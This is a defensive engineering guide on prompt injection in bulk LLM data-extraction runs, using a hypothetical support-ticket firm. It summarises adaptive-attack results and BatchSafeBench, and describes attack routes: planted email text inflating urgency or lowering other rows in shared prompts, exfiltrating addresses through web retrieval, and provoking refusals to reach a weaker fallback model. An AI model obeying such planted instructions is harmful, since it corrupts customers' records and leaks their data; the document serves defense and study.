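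Across three benchmarks, DataFilter reduced the average attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2%, while the main model's usefulness fell by about 1%. Prompt sandwiching left the rate at 22.8%. The tests excluded attacks that a computer optimizes against a particular model, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced of these can break all existing defenses.

The ticket firm would face a harder choice than the benchmarks suggest, because a sentence such as "Please treat this as urgent" is both a request and evidence of urgency. Deleting it may make the urgency score too low, but keeping it lets a customer push the score up. The firm would have to decide how much a customer's own assessment should count before any filter could handle such sentences correctly.

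### Attackers who adapt

Most of the rates above come from attack texts that the researchers fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against attacks revised to defeat each one. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

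| Defense | Approach | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks parts of the prompt | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the instructions | above 95% |
| StruQ | trains the model | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | detect injections | above 90% |
| PIGuard | detects injections | 71% |
| MELON | runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

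With fixed attack texts, the attack success rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and sandwiching and 2% for Meta-SecAlign. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected group of tests, the participants collectively defeated every defense, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. DataFilter was not among the 12 defenses tested.

These attackers could make many attempts, see the results and use a lot of computing power. A customer of the ticket firm never sees the model's output, but could practice on the same commercial model with a guessed prompt. The risk from a determined attacker is therefore probably between the low rates in fixed tests and the high rates in adaptive ones.

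Many of the tests also used agents with tools, where an attack succeeded if the agent took an unauthorized action. In one test closer to the ticket run, the model was supposed to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the attacker made it sort messages into spam and normal mail instead. A schema that allowed only "positive" and "negative" would have blocked those answers, but it would not have stopped an attacker who wanted the model to answer "positive".

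Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and the hidden text in the hireEZ CVs was mostly unsophisticated. The study of those CVs found no computer-optimized attacks. For the ticket firm, marking and filtering are worth their low cost, but the firm should not rely on them to pay refunds automatically.

### Rates for current models

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on October 7, 2026 that its model GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The indirect injection score is the relevant one for emails and CVs.

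If that score is the share of attacks the model resisted, 2.87% succeeded. At that rate, if 100 of the firm's 10,000 emails contained planted instructions similar to those in the test, about three would work. But if one person sent 100 different attempts, each with an independent 2.87% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one would work is 1 − 0.9713¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

This calculation is only a rough guide because the published figure is a single rate for indirect injection as a whole. It doesn't measure how often GPT-6 Sol would put a false value in a ticket after reading one email.

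High scores on familiar tests are also less informative than they used to be. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that searches for successful attacks so that the company can fix the weaknesses before a wider release.

Harder tests tend to focus on agents. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests current models on long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It checks for serious consequences, including stolen data, ransomware and unauthorized changes to systems. A wrong number in a valid record is a different kind of failure, and a model's score on one may not predict its score on the other.

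The phishing, CV-labeling and peer-review experiments are closer to single-pass extraction because the model reads a document and returns a value from a fixed set. The peer-review results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are therefore more relevant to the ticket firm than an agent score would be, though Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025.

The firm can get a more useful figure by testing its own prompt, schema and model. It could start with several hundred old emails for which employees have agreed on the right values, and process them twice unchanged to see how much the closed fields vary between runs. It could then add planted text to copies of the emails, process those, and count how many additional values change. The planted text should include false claims as well as instructions, and the firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the amount of reasoning.

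## Bulk runs: one record per request or many records per prompt

The ticket firm can send each of its 10,000 emails to the model in a separate request, or put 20 emails in each prompt and ask for 20 results. Developers call both methods batching. An email sent alone can influence only its own row, but an email that shares a prompt with 19 others can influence all 20 rows.

### Batch services and shared prompts

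A batch service lets the firm upload many model requests together and collect the replies later. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that takes up to 100,000 requests at half the normal price and finishes most batches within an hour. OpenAI's *Batch API* describes the same discount for up to 50,000 requests. Each request has its own prompt, so the firm can still give the model one email at a time.

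A shared prompt puts several records in one request. This saves money because the model processes the firm's instructions once per group instead of once per record.

| | One email per request | Shared prompt of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for 10,000 emails | 10,000 | 500 |
| What links a result to its ticket | a label the firm attached | the order or numbering in the model's reply |
| Rows lost if one request fails | 1 | 20 |
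| Rows one email can influence | 1 | 20 |

Both providers warn that replies may come back in a different order from the requests, so they require a label, `custom_id`, on every request. If the firm uses its ticket numbers as labels, ordinary code can match each reply to its ticket. When many emails share one prompt, the model has to keep the results in order. If it skips an email or merges two, every later result may end up on the wrong ticket.

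*SEMA* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research database engine that can put several rows in one prompt. The engine asks for a JSON array so that the model returns a consistent number of results, but even 20 results for 20 emails may not match the emails one to one. Qi and colleagues warn that shared prompts break "tuple-independent execution", in which the engine evaluates each row separately, and that the results can differ from those of separate requests. These differences can arise without an attacker.

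Anthropic's documentation states that its service processes each request independently, "with no data leakage between requests". OpenAI's guide describes each line of the uploaded file as an individual request but does not explicitly address isolation. A firm could also submit 500 shared prompts through either service, but isolation between requests would not separate the 20 emails inside each prompt.

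#### What sharing a prompt saves

If the instructions take 1,500 tokens and an average email takes 300, processing 10,000 emails in separate requests uses 18 million input tokens. Putting 20 emails in each prompt uses 3.75 million. At Anthropic's listed batch prices, sharing prompts would reduce the input cost from $0.90 to $0.19 with Claude Haiku 5.5, or from $36 to $7.50 with Claude Opus 5.5. The output costs about the same either way.

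For 10,000 emails, these savings are too small to justify mixing customers' text in one prompt. They matter more for millions of records, or when every request needs the same long reference document. Even then, the firm can first try prompt caching, which keeps one email per prompt and lets the provider reuse its work on the identical opening of each prompt. Anthropic allows caching in its batch service, on top of the batch discount, and reports that typically 30% to 98% of requests benefit.

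### How many records one email can reach

Suppose 0.1% of the firm's emails contain injected text. With separate requests, the model reads injected text while producing 10 of the 10,000 rows.

With n emails per prompt, a row is exposed if any of those n emails contains injected text. If every email independently has a 0.1% chance of containing it, the expected number of exposed rows is:

```text
10,000 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

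n = 20:  10,000 × (1 − 0.999²⁰) ≈ 198
```

About 188 of those 198 rows belong to customers whose own emails were harmless. For small groups, the number grows almost in proportion to the group's size:

| Emails per prompt | Requests | Exposed rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 20 | 500 | 198 |
| 50 | 200 | 488 |

The independence assumption may be wrong. If one person sends all 10 emails within a minute and the firm fills its prompts in order of arrival, the emails may all go into one prompt and expose only 20 rows. If the emails arrive throughout the day, they will probably go into 10 different prompts and expose 200 rows.

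The model may also ignore the injected text, so an exposed row will not necessarily change. If every exposed row had a 5% chance of changing, the firm could expect 0.5 altered rows with separate requests and about 10 with shared prompts of 20. Rows in the same prompt would probably not change independently, so the firm might see one prompt with 20 altered rows and many with none.

Sharing a prompt also lets an attacker try to change other people's results. A customer can try to raise the urgency of their own ticket even when their email has its own request, but in a shared prompt they can also try to lower the urgency of the other tickets. Job applicants have an even clearer motive, because one applicant benefits when the others score badly. The model could also copy one customer's details into another customer's summary, which would be a privacy problem even if nobody intended it.

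### BatchSafeBench

In *Efficient but Vulnerable*, Yue and Yao (2025) measured how often one query in a shared prompt changes the answers to the others. To build BatchSafeBench, they divided 200 school math problems and 200 reading questions into 80 groups of five. They made 100 prompts from each group, each with a different attack instruction added to a randomly chosen question, for a total of 8,000.

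Half the attacks were content attacks, meant to add something such as an advertisement or a link to every answer. The other half were reasoning attacks, meant to change the answers, for example by altering every number in the same way. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each attack had worked and checked some of its judgments by hand.

They then repeated the tests with an added instruction that told the model to treat each query independently. Finally, they added text to the attacks that was meant to override this instruction. The table shows average attack success rates:

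| Model | No defense | Added instruction | Added instruction and override text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.2% | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 test prompts) | 96.8% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

Without the added instruction, reasoning attacks cut GPT-4o's accuracy on the math problems from 92.0% to 24.6%. The instruction almost completely protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was not enough to protect the other models.

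When Yue and Yao increased the group size from five to ten, attack success rates fell by less than one percentage point for GPT-4o and Claude, and by four to five points for two small open models. If the rate stays about the same when the group doubles, a successful attacker changes about twice as many answers.

Attacks worked best in the first question, and better in the last than in the middle. If a firm fills its prompts in order of arrival, an attacker might be able to aim for the first position, so a firm that must put several emails in one prompt should at least shuffle them.

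In the ticket run, a single abusive email could also leave the 19 other customers in the same prompt without a row. In another test, the researchers replaced the added content with hate speech. Success rates fell sharply for every model except DeepSeek-R1, partly because most models refused to answer some prompts.

#### Detecting an affected prompt

Yue and Yao also trained a detector that reads a model's internal state after it has processed the prompt. For attack instructions like those in the detector's training data, it was right in 98.1% of cases with Llama 3.2 3B and 94.3% with Qwen2.5 7B. For new instructions, it averaged 93.2% and 92.1%.

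Half of the prompts in that test contained an attack, whereas only about 10 of the ticket firm's 500 shared prompts would. If the detector were 93% accurate on both kinds of prompt, it would catch about 9 of the 10 but also flag about 34 harmless prompts. The firm could then process each email from the flagged prompts separately, as the researchers suggest. That would add fewer than 900 requests, which is affordable, but the detector needs access to the model's internal state, which customers of hosted models usually don't have.

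#### What the results mean for the ticket run

These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and answered in free text. An enforced schema would have blocked some of the content attacks, because a link can't fit in `urgency` or `category`, though it can fit in `summary`. A schema would do less against reasoning attacks, since an urgency of 5 for all 20 tickets is valid.

*Safety in Batches* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that shared prompts also make newer models less likely to refuse harmful questions, but did not test whether one record can change another's result.

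The published rates are therefore weak evidence about a current model with an enforced schema. A firm that wants to put several emails in one prompt can extend its own planted-text test by also running the emails in groups and counting the changes in the other emails' rows.

A test on ordinary emails alone could miss the problem. Qi and colleagues' engine, for example, first tries shared prompts on a small part of the data and abandons them if the results differ too much from those of separate requests. This is a sensible check for ordinary errors, but if 0.1% of emails contain injected text, a random sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing none.

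### A bulk run compared with an agent

Most of the serious incidents and demonstrations so far involved agents that could look up records or take actions. A bulk run with one email per request gives an attacker much less to work with:

| | Interactive agent | Bulk run with one email per request |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | may query databases, change records or send messages | none, if the firm leaves them out |
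| Memory | earlier messages and tool results stay in the prompt | each request starts from the same fixed prompt |
| Secrets in the prompt | may include private records or credentials it has read | none, if the firm keeps them out of its instructions |
| Feedback to the attacker | often a reply or a visible action within seconds | at most a delayed effect, such as a faster answer |
| Human attention | a user usually sees the final answer | nobody reads most of the rows |

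#### Risks that fall without tools

In an example from Summers and colleagues, a user asks a database agent to summarize products, and the agent reads a malicious description and deletes the table. In a bulk run, a model that reads the same description can only write a bad summary of that product, because it has no connection to the database.

Batched requests can still use tools. Anthropic's service lets them use web search, web page retrieval, code execution and MCP connections to outside systems. It can also run more steps in one turn for a batched request than for an ordinary one. Suppose the firm turns on web page retrieval so that the model can check parcel tracking pages. An attacker could then inject text telling the model to put a customer's address into a web request to the attacker's server. The firm should instead look up the parcel with ordinary code and add the result to the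 prompt.

Summers and colleagues object that many secure designs for agents allow only queries that developers wrote in advance. This restriction barely limits the ticket run, because every email needs the same treatment.

#### Risks that fall because of the schema

The schema prevents the output from including extra fields and prevents closed fields from carrying instructions to a later model. The same limits could apply to an agent's final answer, but they would not apply to its earlier tool calls.

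#### Risks that rise without a reader

Somebody who asks an agent a question may notice a strange answer. But an employee would need about 28 hours to check the firm's 10,000 rows at ten seconds each, so a false value usually remains until it causes visible trouble.

Human review is an imperfect safeguard for agents too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Moving from an agent to a bulk run therefore loses less protection than it might seem, especially if the agent's users had stopped reading its approval requests.

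Because the prompt is fixed, the same mistake can also recur across many records and runs. If an attacker finds wording that raises the urgency score, it may keep working every night until the firm changes its prompt or model. An unclear instruction from the firm can produce thousands of wrong rows in one run, whereas an agent's user might complain after the third error.

Limited feedback partly offsets this. An attacker can revise a message to a chatbot within seconds, but a nightly run may give feedback only once a day, and perhaps not at all. But the attacker can send many versions at once or practice on the same commercial model, so the delay mostly hinders people with little skill or patience. It is hard to say how much the delay reduces successful attacks on bulk runs without published measurements.

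### The map-reduce pattern

A bulk run produces separate rows, but the firm usually wants to combine them, for instance in a monthly count of complaints. *Design Patterns* describes a safe way to do this, the LLM map-reduce pattern, named after a method for dividing large computations among many machines.

1. In the map step, a separate model request reads each untrusted item. It has no tools that could do harm.
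2. The request returns a limited result, such as a number or a true/false value.
3. In the reduce step, ordinary code or another model combines the results.

If another model combines the results, software first checks them, for example with a pattern that accepts only numbers. That model can then use tools.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A simple agent would read all the files itself, so one malicious file could make it send private documents to an attacker. In the map-reduce version, a separate model request reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included in the email, but could have done the same by writing a real invoice.

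The ticket run is already a map step. For the monthly count, the reduce step can be an ordinary query:

```sql
SELECT category, count(*) AS tickets
FROM tickets
GROUP BY category;
```

*Design Patterns* recommends that code in the reduce step use operations that tolerate tampering with individual inputs. Counting 10,000 tickets by category works well because one false category only moves one ticket from one total to another. But a single email can change a maximum, so it can set off an alert if the firm notifies a manager whenever any ticket has an urgency of 5.

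Suppose the firm instead sends the alert when more than 50 tickets in a day have an urgency of 5. With separate requests, an attacker would need 51 successful emails if no honest customer had an urgent problem. With 20 tickets per prompt, three could be enough, because each could change all 20 rows in its prompt. The map-reduce pattern protects the total only if the map step handles each item separately.

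The pattern could also replace a prompt that compares several documents. In the CV-ranking experiment by Baxi and colleagues, one prompt contained all ten CVs, so an instruction in one CV could affect the positions of all ten. A firm could instead have the model score each CV separately, then sort the scores with ordinary code. An applicant could still inflate their own score but could no longer tell the model to lower the others. However, the scores might be less consistent because the model couldn't compare the candidates directly, and several candidates might tie.

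Some tasks can't be split this way. A model has to read both emails to decide whether two customers are describing the same faulty product. *Design Patterns* acknowledges that strict separation is impossible for some tasks, and that an incorrect result can still cause harm, such as moving a file to the wrong folder.

### Model functions in SQL engines

Some databases can now carry out a bulk run themselves, through SQL functions that call a language model. Liskowski, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cortex AISQL*, describe the functions offered by Snowflake, a cloud data platform. If the firm keeps its emails in a table there, an analyst can write:

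```sql
SELECT ticket_id,
       AI_CLASSIFY(email_text,
         ['delivery', 'billing', 'returns', 'damage',
          'account', 'product', 'complaint', 'other'])
FROM emails;
```

This differs from text-to-SQL because a person writes the query and the model supplies only a value for each row. The engine receives that value as data, so an apostrophe in it can't change the query.

#### Functions that read one row

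`AI_CLASSIFY` picks from a list of categories, `AI_FILTER` returns true or false, and `AI_COMPLETE` generates free text. According to Liskowski and colleagues, `AI_CLASSIFY` and `AI_COMPLETE` process each row independently. Snowflake also says `AI_COMPLETE` generates one response per table row. These statements describe how the engine divides the work, which is weaker than a promise to keep rows isolated for security. A firm that depends on isolation should ask for that promise in writing.

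Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* lists similar functions for its BigQuery database, with an optimized mode that scales to millions or billions of rows. Firms should ask how such modes save work, because one way is to combine several rows in one prompt.

To save money, Snowflake's engine may use a small model for most rows in an `AI_FILTER` query and send a row to a larger model only when the small model's result is uncertain. In tests on six datasets with Llama models, this reduced the average running time by 65.5%. F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false matches, fell from 0.812 to 0.777.

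An attacker may therefore need to mislead only the small model. If injected text makes the small model confidently wrong, the larger model never sees the row. Liskowski and colleagues measured speed and accuracy on public datasets, so their results don't show how often this would happen. A firm that tests its system with planted text should run its actual query, because testing the larger model directly could give false reassurance.

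An email can also interrupt the run. By default, an error on one row stops Snowflake's Cortex AI functions (*Error handling for Cortex AI Functions*, 2025). Snowflake also states that an input too long for the model's context window causes an error, so one extremely long email could stop the whole query. Since December 2025, users have been able to let three of the functions continue past non-fatal errors. The firm can also use another built-in function to count an email's tokens before processing it, and pass unusually long messages to an employee.

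#### Functions that combine rows

`AI_SUMMARIZE_AGG` summarizes a whole column of text, and `AI_AGG` does the same with the user's own instructions, such as a request for the three most common complaints. These functions use shared prompts by design:

1. The engine collects rows until they reach a size limit.
2. A model extracts the important information from that group.
3. When the extracts become too long, a model combines several into one.
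4. The engine repeats this until one text remains, and a model turns it into the final summary.

If all the rows fit in a single prompt, the engine skips the intermediate steps. Either way, text from one customer can influence what the model writes about the others. An instruction that survives step 2 enters another prompt in step 3. This resembles a stored prompt injection, but it happens within a single query.

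The harm is limited if the output is only a report that a manager reads as plain text. When a count would answer the question, the firm can classify each row separately and use SQL to count the rows in each category. This gives less detail but keeps each customer's words out of the prompts used to classify other customers' rows.

#### When the engine rewrites a query

The query engine may also combine records that an analyst's query treats separately. Liskowski and colleagues give the example of matching four product reviews to six categories. Checking every pair would take 24 model calls, but the engine can give the model one review at a time with all six categories as choices, which takes four calls. On one benchmark, this reduced the running time from 4.4 hours to 3.8 minutes.

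This is an excellent trade if the firm's staff wrote the categories. But suppose a marketplace matches reviews to product names that sellers typed. In a pairwise check, text hidden in one product name can affect only whether a review matches that product. After the rewrite, the name appears in the same prompt as its competitors, and the hidden text could make the model less likely to choose them. The analyst's query looks the same in both cases.

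Examples in the prompt can cause a similar problem. *Prompt as a Data Type* (Martins and Vossen, 2026) describes PromptDB, a research system that stores prompts in a database and fills in one support ticket at a time. It can improve a prompt by adding the categories that the database's rules permit. It can also select existing rows as examples for the model to imitate.

If one of those examples is a customer's ticket with injected text, that text enters every prompt that includes the example. A single email could then affect all 10,000 rows, even though each request classifies only one ticket. The firm should use examples that its own staff wrote or checked, and keep them fixed for the whole run.

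## Checking records before and after loading

Nobody reads most of the rows in a bulk run, so ordinary code has to catch what it can between the model's reply and the `tickets` table. Suppose O'Brien, whose ticket is number 4471, asks when a parcel of garden gloves will arrive. The parcel is one day late, and the model returns:

```json
{"category": "Delivery", "urgency": 5, "refund_requested": false,
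 "customer_name": "O'Brien",
 "summary": "The customer's parcel of garden gloves has not arrived."}
```

The record lists an urgency of 5, but the correct value is 2. The wrong value could have come from planted text, a false claim or an honest mistake, and the load step handles all three the same way.

### One row through the load step

| Check | What it catches | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
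| The request finished normally | refusals and replies that stop partway | complete replies with wrong content |
| The reply is valid JSON | stray text and broken quoting | any valid JSON |
| The values follow the firm's rules | an urgency of 9, an unknown category, an overlong summary | a false value within the rules |
| The ID and permissions come from the firm's system | a row attached to someone else's ticket | false values on the right ticket |
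| The values agree with trusted records | a refund request for an order that doesn't exist | claims about which the firm has no record |
| The whole run looks normal | missing rows, a sudden jump in one category | a few false rows among thousands |

#### Did the request finish?

Anthropic's service attaches a stop reason to every successful reply. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven, and only `end_turn` means that the model completed its response naturally. The load step should accept only replies marked `end_turn` and hold all others, including any with a stop reason that Anthropic adds later. A reply marked `tool_use` would indicate a mistake in the firm's setup, because the ticket run should have no tools.

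Checking the finish reason doesn't always catch a refusal. In OpenAI's example of a refusal, the finish reason is `stop`, the same as for an ordinary answer, so the load step also has to check the separate `refusal` field.

Anthropic suggests trying a fallback model after a refusal. This lets the run continue, but it gives the sender some influence over which model reads the email. If the fallback is easier to mislead, an attacker could provoke a refusal on purpose. The firm should at least record which model produced each row. If refusals are rare, it can send those emails to an employee instead.

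#### Parsing and validation

A validation library lets a developer declare the rules once and apply them to every reply. Pydantic does this in Python, and Zod does it in TypeScript. With Pydantic, the rules for a ticket are:

```python
from typing import Literal
from pydantic import BaseModel, ConfigDict, Field, field_validator

class Ticket(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid", strict=True)
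    category: Literal["delivery", "billing", "returns", "damage",
                      "account", "product", "complaint", "other"]
    urgency: int = Field(ge=1, le=5)
    refund_requested: bool
    customer_name: str = Field(max_length=100)
    summary: str = Field(max_length=200)

    @field_validator("category", mode="before")
    @classmethod
    def ignore_case(cls, value):
        return value.lower() if isinstance(value, str) else value

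ticket = Ticket.model_validate_json(reply)
```

The last line parses the reply and checks it. The `ignore_case` function changes "Delivery" to "delivery", so O'Brien's row passes. Without the strict setting, Pydantic would convert some values of the wrong type, such as the text "5" to the number 5, and the firm would not learn that the model had broken the schema.

OpenAI lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" as a benefit of its structured output feature, but this covers only format. Anthropic's feature also has limitations, including no support for number ranges, and someone at the firm may later change provider or turn off schema enforcement. The second check takes almost no effort and still works in all these cases.

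The load step should parse each reply once and pass on the parsed values. JSON parsers differ in how they treat a field that appears twice, so if a second program parses the original text, it may load a value the first program never checked.

A string can also pass every validation rule and still fail in the database. For example, JSON can encode a null character, which PostgreSQL cannot store in a text column. If the load step inserts all 10,000 rows in one transaction, that error cancels the other 9,999 inserts. It is safer to reject such characters during validation, or to insert the rows in separate transactions.

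#### IDs and permissions

The load step takes the ticket number from the label on the request, then uses it to look up the customer's account and order. The model's reply does not affect whose record the row belongs to or who may see it. The firm's record of the sender can still be wrong, because an outsider can forge an email's "From" address. The firm needs better evidence of identity, such as a login, before it acts on an account.

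The labels also let the firm account for every email. A run of 10,000 emails might end with 9,930 valid rows, 58 held rows and 12 failed requests. If the total is below 10,000, at least one customer's email is missing.

#### Trusted records

O'Brien's row has passed every check so far and still has an urgency of 5, but the order system shows that the order is a pair of gloves due yesterday. Suppose the firm allows an urgency of 5 on a delivery ticket only if the order contains a time-critical item or is more than 14 days late. Ordinary code can then hold the row. The rule would not have caught an urgency of 3, which would also have been wrong.

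For existing customers, the letter program can take the name from the account instead of the model's output, which removes one untrusted string from the letters. Mismatches between the email and the account often have innocent causes, such as a husband writing about his wife's order, so they are a reason to hold a row but not to discard it.

This resembles a pattern in OWASP's 2026 list that the security testing company Citadelo (2026) summarizes as "claim, check, act": the system separates generation from execution and verifies claims in between. Koide and colleagues also used trusted records in their phishing detector, but they put the list of real domain names in the model's prompt. When ordinary code checks the model's answer against the records instead, planted text can't affect the result of the comparison.

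#### Staging and quarantine

The load step writes each row to `tickets_staging`, a table that the routing program and the dashboard can't read. It adds the run's number and a status of "passed" or "held". When the run is complete, a second program checks the totals and promotes the good rows:

```sql
INSERT INTO tickets (run_id, ticket_id, category, urgency,
                     refund_requested, customer_name, summary)
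SELECT run_id, ticket_id, category, urgency,
       refund_requested, customer_name, summary
FROM tickets_staging
WHERE run_id = 212 AND status = 'passed';
```

Waiting for the whole run to finish makes it possible to spot some problems that can't be seen in any single row, such as a category that has doubled overnight. However, the delay may matter for tickets that really are urgent.

O'Brien's row stays in quarantine until an employee compares it with the email, changes the urgency to 2 and releases it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends giving reviewers easy access to the original material for such checks. O'Brien is still waiting for an answer, so the firm can put a ticket without the model's values in a general queue.

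If 3% of the rows go into quarantine, an employee who spends a minute on each needs five hours to review them. An attacker could add to this work by sending many emails that fail the checks, until staff start releasing rows without reading them. The firm should therefore monitor how many rows are in quarantine as well as what they contain.

### Limits on the loading program

The load step needs very little access to the database:

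```sql
GRANT INSERT ON tickets_staging TO ticket_loader;
```

The `ticket_loader` role can add rows to one table. It can't read, change or delete anything, and because it doesn't own the table, it can't alter its columns or drop it. The promoting program has its own role and password. If one program held the passwords for both roles, a flaw in it would expose both tables.

Parameterized queries already prevent SQL injection through the values, so these limits matter mainly if a developer later forgets a placeholder. They don't prevent false values, since an insert-only role can still insert 10,000 false rows. They also stop the program from checking whether it has already inserted a ticket, but a uniqueness rule on the run and ticket numbers makes the database reject duplicates.

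According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 list treats permissions as excessive when, for example, an integration can update and delete data that it only needs to read. The European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) requires developers to assess the risk of an AI system's permissions on other systems and to grant only those it needs to function.

#### Money

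Suppose the firm automatically refunds up to $20 when its records show a matching order that it hasn't already refunded. The $20 limit doesn't cap the total, so 500 successful emails about different orders could cost $10,000. Capping automatic refunds at $400 a day limits the loss, though honest customers may have to wait once the firm reaches the cap.

Ordinary code should enforce these limits, because a model may not follow a limit in its prompt. The code should check them when the row arrives and again when the payment happens, since an employee may have refunded the order in between. According to Respan, OWASP similarly advises that a deterministic policy engine check the arguments of a privileged call again at the moment of execution.

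The model run also needs a spending limit. Citadelo recommends token-based cost controls with a hard cap, because limiting the number of requests isn't enough when one request can use far more computation than another. For the ticket firm, this could mean setting a maximum email length and automatically stopping the run at twice its usual cost.

#### Approval

SC Media reports that OWASP recommends explicit confirmation before a model can trigger anything irreversible. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists database updates among the actions that need human approval. Following that advice for every insert would require 10,000 approvals per run. A workable version is for a person to approve the run once before promotion, and to approve large refunds and changes to customers' accounts individually.

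Whoever approves a refund should see the original email and the order, because an attacker may have controlled what the model's summary says. ETSI requires technical measures to support human oversight wherever a firm relies on it to control a risk. Showing the reviewer only a model-written summary and an approve button would be a poor way to meet that requirement.

### Source labels on free text

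The load step can record where each free-text value came from, using fixed labels that the developer wrote:

| Column | Label |
|---|---|
| `customer_name` | copied by a model from a customer's email |
| `summary` | written by a model from a customer's email |

A program that builds prompts can check the label and keep such text out of prompts for models with tools. A developer who finds the table two years later can also see from the label that the firm didn't write the text in `summary`.

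The `sanitized` mark that Summers and colleagues proposed depends on someone's judgment that a text is safe. A source label records only where the text came from, which no later check can change. If an employee corrects a few words in a summary, the summary should keep its label. A report drafted from labelled summaries needs the label too.

A label in a separate column is easy to lose, because a developer who exports the summaries to another system may omit that column. Putting the warning in the text column's own name, such as `summary_untrusted`, is more durable because anyone who queries the text has to type the warning.

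OWASP also recommends separating and labelling external content in prompts, according to SC Media. Such labels are a form of data marking, which adaptive attacks usually defeated in tests by Nasr and colleagues. Labels are more dependable when ordinary code acts on them.

### Phrase filters, retries and second models

#### Blocking known phrases

A filter can hold any email that contains wording from known attacks. David C advises caution with this method because there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. The filter also catches emails from honest customers, such as "Please ignore my previous email, the parcel has arrived", which closely resembles a familiar attack phrase but should lower the ticket's urgency.

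A match is still worth recording because it may reveal a careless attacker. But it would be a mistake to treat an email without a match as safe and skip the other checks.

#### Automatic retries

When a reply fails validation, many programs ask the model again until a reply passes. This works well for ordinary formatting errors, but if an attack caused the failure, retrying can produce a valid row that hides the attack.

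Suppose a planted text has these invented effects on each attempt: 60% of replies are malformed, 10% are valid but false, and 30% are correct. If the firm holds the email after one malformed reply, it stores a false row 10% of the time. If it allows three retries, and the attempts are independent, the result is:

```text
false row:          0.10 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³) ≈ 0.22
correct row:        0.30 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³) ≈ 0.65
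still malformed:    0.6⁴                           ≈ 0.13
```

Retrying more than doubles the chance of a false row. It also cuts the share of cases that an employee would notice from 60% to 13%. A log that keeps only the final reply would show nothing unusual in the other 87%.

The ticket firm could treat serious schema violations as possible signs of an attack, as Koide and colleagues do. It can retry freely after a network error, but if a reply seriously breaks the schema, it should keep that reply and hold the row even if a second attempt succeeds. With constrained decoding, such failures should be rare enough that holding the affected rows adds little work.

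#### A second model as checker

A second model can detect errors that ordinary code can't, such as a summary that mentions a threat the email doesn't contain. But it has to read the email to do this, which exposes it to the planted text too.

If an attack misleads each of two models 3% of the time and their failures are independent, it misleads both in only 0.09% of cases. If both fail on exactly the same emails, the figure is 3% and the checker adds nothing. Any real pair probably falls between these extremes. Mend.io (2026) argues that a checker from the same model family has the same weaknesses as the model it checks. This is plausible, but Mend.io offers no measurements and has a commercial interest in independent checking because it sells tools for checking AI-written code.

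In earlier experiments by Pedro and colleagues, a checker caught almost every planted text, but nobody was trying to fool it. The checker in PromptArmor's sales workflow approved the attack.

A useful check is to have a different model fill in the closed fields without seeing the first model's answers. Ordinary code then compares the two rows and holds the ticket if they disagree. This doubles the cost of the run, and models can often disagree even without an injection, as the models that labeled CVs did. The firm could therefore hold only tickets where the models disagree about a refund or where their urgency scores differ by at least two.

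### Logs, alerts and rollback

For each row, the firm should be able to find the run number, the original email, every reply including failed attempts, the stop reason and the result of each check. For each run, it needs the model's name and the exact versions of the prompt, the schema and the loading code. David C suggests firms may need to log the model's full input and output. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions and recommends an audit log of changes to prompts.

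Refusals, malformed replies and held rows can reveal an attacker's early attempts, as can the failed tool calls that David C recommends watching for, though the ticket run has no tools and can't produce those. Six held emails from one address in a week are worth investigating even if none did any harm.

The log contains customers' private details and possibly planted text. Respan explains that OWASP's 2026 list includes logs among the channels through which data can leak, so the firm should restrict access to the log and delete old entries on a schedule. It should also avoid giving the log to a troubleshooting assistant that has tools.

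#### Alerts on unusual values

Suppose 4% of the firm's tickets normally have an urgency of 5. In a run of 10,000, that is 400 tickets. If tickets were independent, chance alone would move the count with a standard deviation of about 20:

```text
√(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 20
```

An alert set three standard deviations above the average would go off at about 460. It would probably catch an attack that changed 100 rows but miss one that changed 10. Real counts vary more than this, because a carrier's strike can produce hundreds of urgent tickets at once. The firm should set its threshold from past runs and accept that larger attacks may also go unnoticed.

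A new model version, a product recall and an attack can all trigger the same alert, so an employee has to read some of the emails to find out which it was. ETSI recommends monitoring for gradual changes as well as sudden ones. If the firm compares each run only with the previous week, a slow drift will become part of the baseline, so the firm should also compare runs with a fixed earlier period.

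#### Undoing a run

The run number makes it possible to withdraw a bad run without touching the others:

```sql
UPDATE tickets SET withdrawn = true WHERE run_id = 212;
```

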